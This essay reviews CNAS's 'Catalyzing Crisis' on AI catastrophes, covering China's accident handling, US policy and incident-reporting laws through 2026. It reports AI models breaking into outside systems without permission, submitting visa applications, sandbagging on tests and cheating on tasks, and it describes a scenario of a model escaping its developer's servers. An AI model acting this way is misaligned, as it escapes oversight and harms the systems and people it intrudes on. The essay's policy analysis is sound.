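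### Are AI catastrophes likelier to start in China?

Most of these failures happened in democracies with a free press. This casts some doubt on one of the main claims in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis*, that AI catastrophes are disproportionately likely to originate in China. Drexel and Withers base that claim on the Communist Party's drive to speed up AI, its record of mishandling crises, and its censorship of news about accidents.

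Drexel and Kelley made the argument a year earlier in *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe*. They argue that accidents in America tend to bring stricter rules, while in China the state suppresses news of accidents, so the public cannot demand change and businesses have little reason to be careful. They call the result disaster amnesia. They think it helps explain why nearly four in five Chinese respondents to a 2022 Ipsos poll said AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 percent of Americans.

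The essay's second argument is that during a crisis the leadership finds out late, because local officials who report bad news endanger their careers. China covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the virus went on to infect more than 8,000 people worldwide and kill 774. The government then spent $850 million on public health systems meant to prevent a repeat. But after COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, the government did not acknowledge until 20 January that people could infect each other. By then seven million people had travelled out of the city.

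Drexel and Kelley's example of failed learning is a collision of high-speed trains near Wenzhou in July 2011, which killed 40 people. Officials had wreckage buried at the site. Drexel and Kelley write that the outcry produced scapegoats and loud promises but little improvement in safety. That claim is hard to reconcile with what happened on the railways. China lowered its trains' top speeds, official investigators blamed defective signalling and poor management, and the government abolished the railway ministry in 2013. The high-speed network grew several times larger over the next decade without another collision on that scale.

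Coal mining is a stronger counterexample. By official count, accidents in Chinese coal mines killed 6,995 people in 2002 and 333 in 2018, a fall of 95 percent, while output more than doubled. The government closed thousands of small mines and based officials' promotions partly on the number of deaths in their area. That also gave officials a reason to hide deaths, and Drexel and Kelley write that the Chinese state routinely falsifies death tolls. Concealment could account for some of the fall but probably not most of it.

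So China can learn from accidents. Drexel and Kelley could answer that Wenzhou helps their case, because Chinese people could complain about it online, and censorship has tightened under Xi Jinping since then. Coal mining is also unusually easy for a central government to manage. The deaths were frequent and their causes were familiar, so Beijing could set a target and punish whoever missed it. SARS and COVID-19 were new, and the first people to see them were doctors and local officials with good reason to keep quiet. An AI catastrophe would probably look more like an epidemic than a mining accident, so the argument about slow recognition is stronger than the argument about amnesia.

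Birkland's definition of a focusing event helps explain why. It requires policymakers and the public to learn of the event at virtually the same time, which censors prevent. Companies can prevent it too. If a model misbehaves inside a private laboratory, its developer will know first and may have commercial reasons to say nothing.

The comparison also looks too generous to the United States. Ohio passed rail safety measures in the spring of 2023, after the derailment that Drexel and Kelley cite. But the federal Railway Safety Act, which senators introduced within a month of the accident, never reached a vote in the full Senate before that Congress ended in January 2025. The essay also doesn't count disasters systematically. Its examples run from Chernobyl to COVID-19, and it concludes that authoritarian states pose the most acute risk, but India was a democracy when gas from a pesticide plant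 killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984, and so was Japan at the time of the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011.

Chinese policy on AI safety has changed since the essay appeared. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley wondered whether Beijing's support for international standards was sincere, and Drexel thought the Chinese writers on AI safety seemed peripheral. A year later, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) found that the subject had become a higher priority for Beijing, though it was still linked to geopolitical competition. China now has a national AI safety body, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as a coalition of existing institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. Its members include prominent figures such as Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Andrew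 Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. But its exact relationship with the government is unclear, and nothing about it guarantees that a local official will report an accident promptly.

As of December 2026, American companies still make the strongest models, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. If the greatest danger comes from the most capable AI, it should appear in America first. Drexel and Kelley accept that America faces a high risk of costly failures, but they reply that developers can steal or copy advanced models and strip out the safety features. That reply is fairly persuasive when the lead is only a few months. The short lead also makes it hard to say what counts as "originating from China", because China now produces the best models whose weights anyone can download. If a criminal in Europe used one of them to attack a hospital, Chinese censorship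 would have contributed little to the attack.

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, argue that talk of an arms race with China has become an excuse for putting AI into weapons and critical infrastructure without meeting established safety standards. Their paper, *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), includes Drexel and Kelley's essay among its examples of such talk. They draw a comparison with Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb and who helped invent modern risk analysis during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr proposed an upper limit for the risk from nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He also thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure risks and let society decide which to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West add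 that unreliable AI would weaken the American military against China.

This objection applies more to some of the essay's readers than to the essay itself. Drexel and Kelley ask American companies and the government to do more on safety, and they want global standards. Khlaaf and Myers West, for their part, don't try to show that China handles accidents well. But anyone who argues that America should lower its standards and go faster because China is likely to have an accident is assuming that a bigger American lead makes a Chinese accident less likely. Drexel and Kelley's own account suggests that a bigger lead could make one more likely, since they write that the challenger in a race between great powers usually takes more risks than the leader. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, likewise find that Beijing's balance between control and growth shifts with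 how far ahead or behind it thinks it is.

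## What preparation does the report call for, and what has happened since?

*Catalyzing Crisis* came out in June 2024 with five recommendations. Seven months later Donald Trump returned to office and revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that Drexel and Withers wanted agencies to build on. Parts of their advice have continued under other names, but there has been little progress on other parts.

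### The five recommendations

CNAS first asks companies, officials and journalists to use risk terms more precisely, and above all to distinguish "catastrophic" from "existential". Lawmakers have had the best reason to do this, because courts struggle to enforce vague terms. California's 2025 law on frontier models (the most capable ones) covers the risk that a model will contribute in certain listed ways to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. This definition is precise, but it is based on the number of victims and the dollar value of damage rather than on whether a state can cope.

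The federal government has moved in the opposite direction. On 29 September 2026, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence*, 2026). Researchers had used "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far beyond human ability, often in arguments about extinction. Agencies that follow the order now use the same term for such a system and for routine software, such as programs that sort mail.

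The second recommendation is for the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security, among others, to explore "more holistically" what could go wrong as people build AI into high-risk fields. That wording is vague enough that an agency could satisfy it by holding a seminar. A useful review would gather specific facts. A bank regulator, for example, would find out which banks depend on the same model, what happens to payments if it fails, and who can turn it off.

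Biden's 2023 order had already required agencies that oversee critical infrastructure to assess AI risks every year. According to the Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, the order contained 150 requirements, and agencies had completed an estimated 85 percent of them when Trump revoked it. The revocation therefore came after most of the one-off tasks were done, but it ended the requirement to repeat the risk assessments each year.

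Trump's own order on the subject, Executive Order 14409, followed on 2 June 2026 and concentrates on cybersecurity. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) lists among its measures a clearinghouse for AI-related cyber threats and wider access to defensive AI tools for state and local authorities. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a continuing shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to AI security, such as protecting them from attackers. Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that in October a White House task force asked the president's science advisers to study AI risks in three areas: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and control of the models themselves. Finance and nuclear command,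 both on CNAS's list, are not named among them.

The advice on testing has fared better. Drexel and Withers wanted the government to support better ways of finding out the capabilities of foundation models, which are large, general-purpose models that companies adapt to many tasks. In June 2025 the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute, which Biden had created, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and shifted its mission from safety toward innovation, but the testing continued. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI has voluntary agreements with major developers to check models before release for dangers involving cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. The June 2026 order added a classified test of cyber abilities and, as JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* reports, a voluntary scheme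 for government access 30 days before release.

CAISI is short of money, though. In CNAS's *Washington Can't Afford to Ignore AI's Warning Shot* (2026), Ruby Scanlon and Janet Egan put its annual budget at roughly $10 million and that of its British counterpart at about $88 million. They also point out that nobody in government oversees the models companies use internally, which in early 2026 were about two months ahead of the public ones. Some models deliberately do badly when they recognise a test, so even a well-funded tester could pass a dangerous model.

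Planning for catastrophes abroad, the fourth recommendation, has made the least visible progress. It would require ways to learn quickly of an accident overseas, and enough spare equipment and medicine to cope if the effects reached the United States. Better cyber defences help wherever an attack starts. But most of the US government's effort in 2026 has gone into getting American companies to behave well, and audits of those companies don't show what is happening in laboratories in China.

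The last recommendation, on international measures, starts from existing work on autonomous weapons and on AI in nuclear command. In November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but neither government put this in a written statement. That same month, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons without deciding whether the rules would be binding.

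In September 2026, the United States took a more practical step by announcing a regular AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This is the only measure that also serves the fourth recommendation. However, the people at each end of the channel can only share what they know, and Chinese local officials have often kept bad news from Beijing.

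### Has AI changed the risks since 2024?

Drexel and Withers wrote that deep-learning systems did not yet significantly alter the catastrophic risk in any one field, at least not obviously. This is no longer true in cybersecurity.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another company's systems without any human telling them to, and Scanlon and Egan called the incident a warning shot. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, counts four cases in which Anthropic's models entered outside systems without permission, and mentions a testing incident at Meta. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that by early December the National Security Agency was urging an immediate upgrade of encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. American officials saw no immediate and widespread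 threat, but banks, hospitals and armies all depend on encryption, so a serious weakness could hurt many countries at once.

Evidence has also grown that developers cannot fully control their models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, found that at least one in six successes by frontier models on its hardest tasks involved cheating. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that real danger is considerably closer than it was three years ago, according to the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR, 2026). Amodei's company sells this technology, so the test results are better evidence than his opinion.

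None of these incidents came near a catastrophe on CNAS's scale. They mostly concern computer systems, so they provide little evidence about whether AI has made a financial collapse or an accidental nuclear exchange more likely. The 2024 judgement may still hold for those fields.

### Who would be in charge?

The five recommendations don't specify which agency would command the response to a catastrophe, what emergency powers it could use, or which bills Congress should have ready. An official who followed all five could still be unsure what to do on the first day.

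Existing law leaves gaps. Under the Stafford Act, the main federal law on disaster relief, a president can declare a major disaster for a natural catastrophe or for any fire, flood or explosion. A nationwide failure of banking software would not qualify, though the president could declare an "emergency" instead, which generally brings a narrower range of help. Neither declaration would let officials order a company to turn off a model.

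*Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, which Withers wrote with Janet Egan and Spencer Michaels in November 2025, fills in much of this. Egan and colleagues want the government to be able to notice new risks, change policy quickly and respond to incidents. To notice new risks, they would make CAISI the lead agency on AI risks, fund it accordingly, and protect whistleblowers at AI companies. To change policy quickly, they propose a working group under the White House science office and the National Security Council that would report regularly to Congress. Officials would also draw up contingency plans for particular scenarios.

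"Catalyzing Crisis" also calls for a plan to make testing and information-sharing compulsory if the voluntary arrangements fail. This is the closest thing in CNAS's work on AI to the homeland security plan that Hart and Rudman had ready before 9/11. Companies would know in advance what they risked by not cooperating, and officials would not have to invent a scheme in a hurry.

For incidents themselves, Egan and colleagues recommend regular tabletop exercises, in which the people who would handle a crisis talk through a hypothetical one. For example, an exercise might begin with a developer reporting that a model is running on rented servers outside the developer's control. The company that owns the servers wants a legal order before it cuts off a paying customer. The FBI wants the servers left on as evidence, while the cybersecurity agency wants them off. If the participants finish unsure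 who has the authority to decide, the exercise has been useful because it exposed that gap.

They would also set up a way to review each incident. The closest model was the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and outside experts that investigated major hacks. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were still investigating Chinese intrusions into American phone companies.

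The proposals still divide authority. CAISI would lead on risk, two White House bodies would share responsibility for the working group, and the cybersecurity agency would keep its own instructions for responders. Trump has since taken a different approach, announcing a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reported. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who can get information from across the government, but running a policy task force is very different from commanding the response to a blackout.

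### Should emergency powers be ready in advance?

An opinion piece in The Progressive (2026) goes beyond plans. It calls for bills that Congress could pass as soon as "the political window opens", and for advance legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system the moment a crisis begins.

That request should make people a little nervous. A president who can shut down AI systems in a crisis also has a lot of say over what counts as a crisis, and could threaten a company for political reasons. Governments tend to find new uses for emergency laws. Congress passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act in 1977 to deal with unusual foreign threats, and in 2025 Trump invoked it to put tariffs on goods from most of the world.

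The power might also be designed for the wrong danger. Legislators who imagine one rogue model in one data centre will write a law for closing data centres, which would not stop criminals from running a published model on their own machines. Using the law could even make an attack worse if it shut down a model that people were relying on to defend a power grid.

Supporters can reply that the likely alternative is a law written in fear after a disaster. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the 9/11 attacks, without much analysis. Legislators who start earlier have time to insist on limits, such as requiring an emergency order to lapse after two weeks unless a judge extends it. Exercises would help officials avoid preparing for the wrong danger, because they could test a draft power on several invented crises and see where it fails. The reply is weaker on misuse, because legal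 limits work only if courts and Congress enforce them, and they are least likely to do so in a real emergency.

Under the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan draft bill published in December 2026, the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take effect after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues say this delay is far too long given how fast AI is advancing. It would also leave the emergency power in place for a year and a half without most of the testing system that should inform its use.

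### How soon should developers report?

Emergency powers are of little use if the government hears about a problem too late. The nuclear industry learned this at Three Mile Island, where the stuck valve repeated a fault that had occurred at another plant. Nobody had passed on information about the earlier fault.

Three states have passed laws that require large developers to report serious incidents, but only California's is in force. It took effect in January 2026 and gives developers 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Progressive's piece mocks the 15-day deadline but doesn't mention the shorter one. From 1 January 2027, New York will allow 72 hours and impose fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. Illinois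 will also be the first state to require yearly independent audits, starting in 2028.

The right deadline for an incident report depends on what the report is for. Three days is soon enough to warn other companies about a flaw that attackers might use on them. Two weeks gives engineers time to work out what happened, which is more useful for preventing a repeat. A regulator could ask for both, with a short notice first and a full account later.

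The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. California's definition includes loss of control over a model if it causes death or bodily injury. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only in some circumstances. The July break-in hurt nobody, so it is doubtful that the law required OpenAI to report it. CNAS wants mandatory federal reporting that covers internal models and how each company monitors them, since a developer can't report an incident it didn't notice. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced an AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, about four weeks before OpenAI's disclosure.

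### What followed the warnings of 2026

The state laws show that legislators don't need a catastrophe to regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked experts for advice and signed a narrower one a year later. No AI disaster occurred between the veto and the signing. New York's governor signed the state's law in December 2025, well before the July incident.

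Washington is a harder test of the idea that alarming events bring reform, because by September 2026 it had both the alarm and the proposed laws. The July disclosure had been in the news for weeks when insiders began to speak out, among them Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction. Two senators, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Senate negotiators were working on another bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared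 Committee this Summer*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed part of the difficulty to Trump's continued opposition to regulation.

Instead, on 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a safety accord. Each company promised to control its models' behaviour, have an internal team check the controls, hire an outside auditor, and have a committee of independent directors oversee all of it. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves. The text reflects the summer's events, as it includes a request that companies make sure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways.

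The Super Intelligence Force followed within a week. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) cites a State Department spokesman who said the force first acted after an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications. The force's leaders told companies that they would not tolerate delayed notification. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of hacks and other failures. The first formal meeting, on 15 October, did not cover new laws or rules.

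In early December the companies agreed to deadlines. By 31 December each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

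By 5 December 2026 Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but the bills had become tougher. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious ones, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Unlike the Senate draft in September, none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act would also put government evaluators inside the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

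It is hard to say how much of this change came from the July incident or the September warnings. The midterm elections, in which AI was a major issue, came between those events and the change. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. It is also early. Even after 9/11, the law creating the Department of Homeland Security took fourteen months to enact.

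Unpassed bills will expire when the new Congress convenes in January, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them with Democrats in control. The task force's 120 days run out on 12 February 2027.
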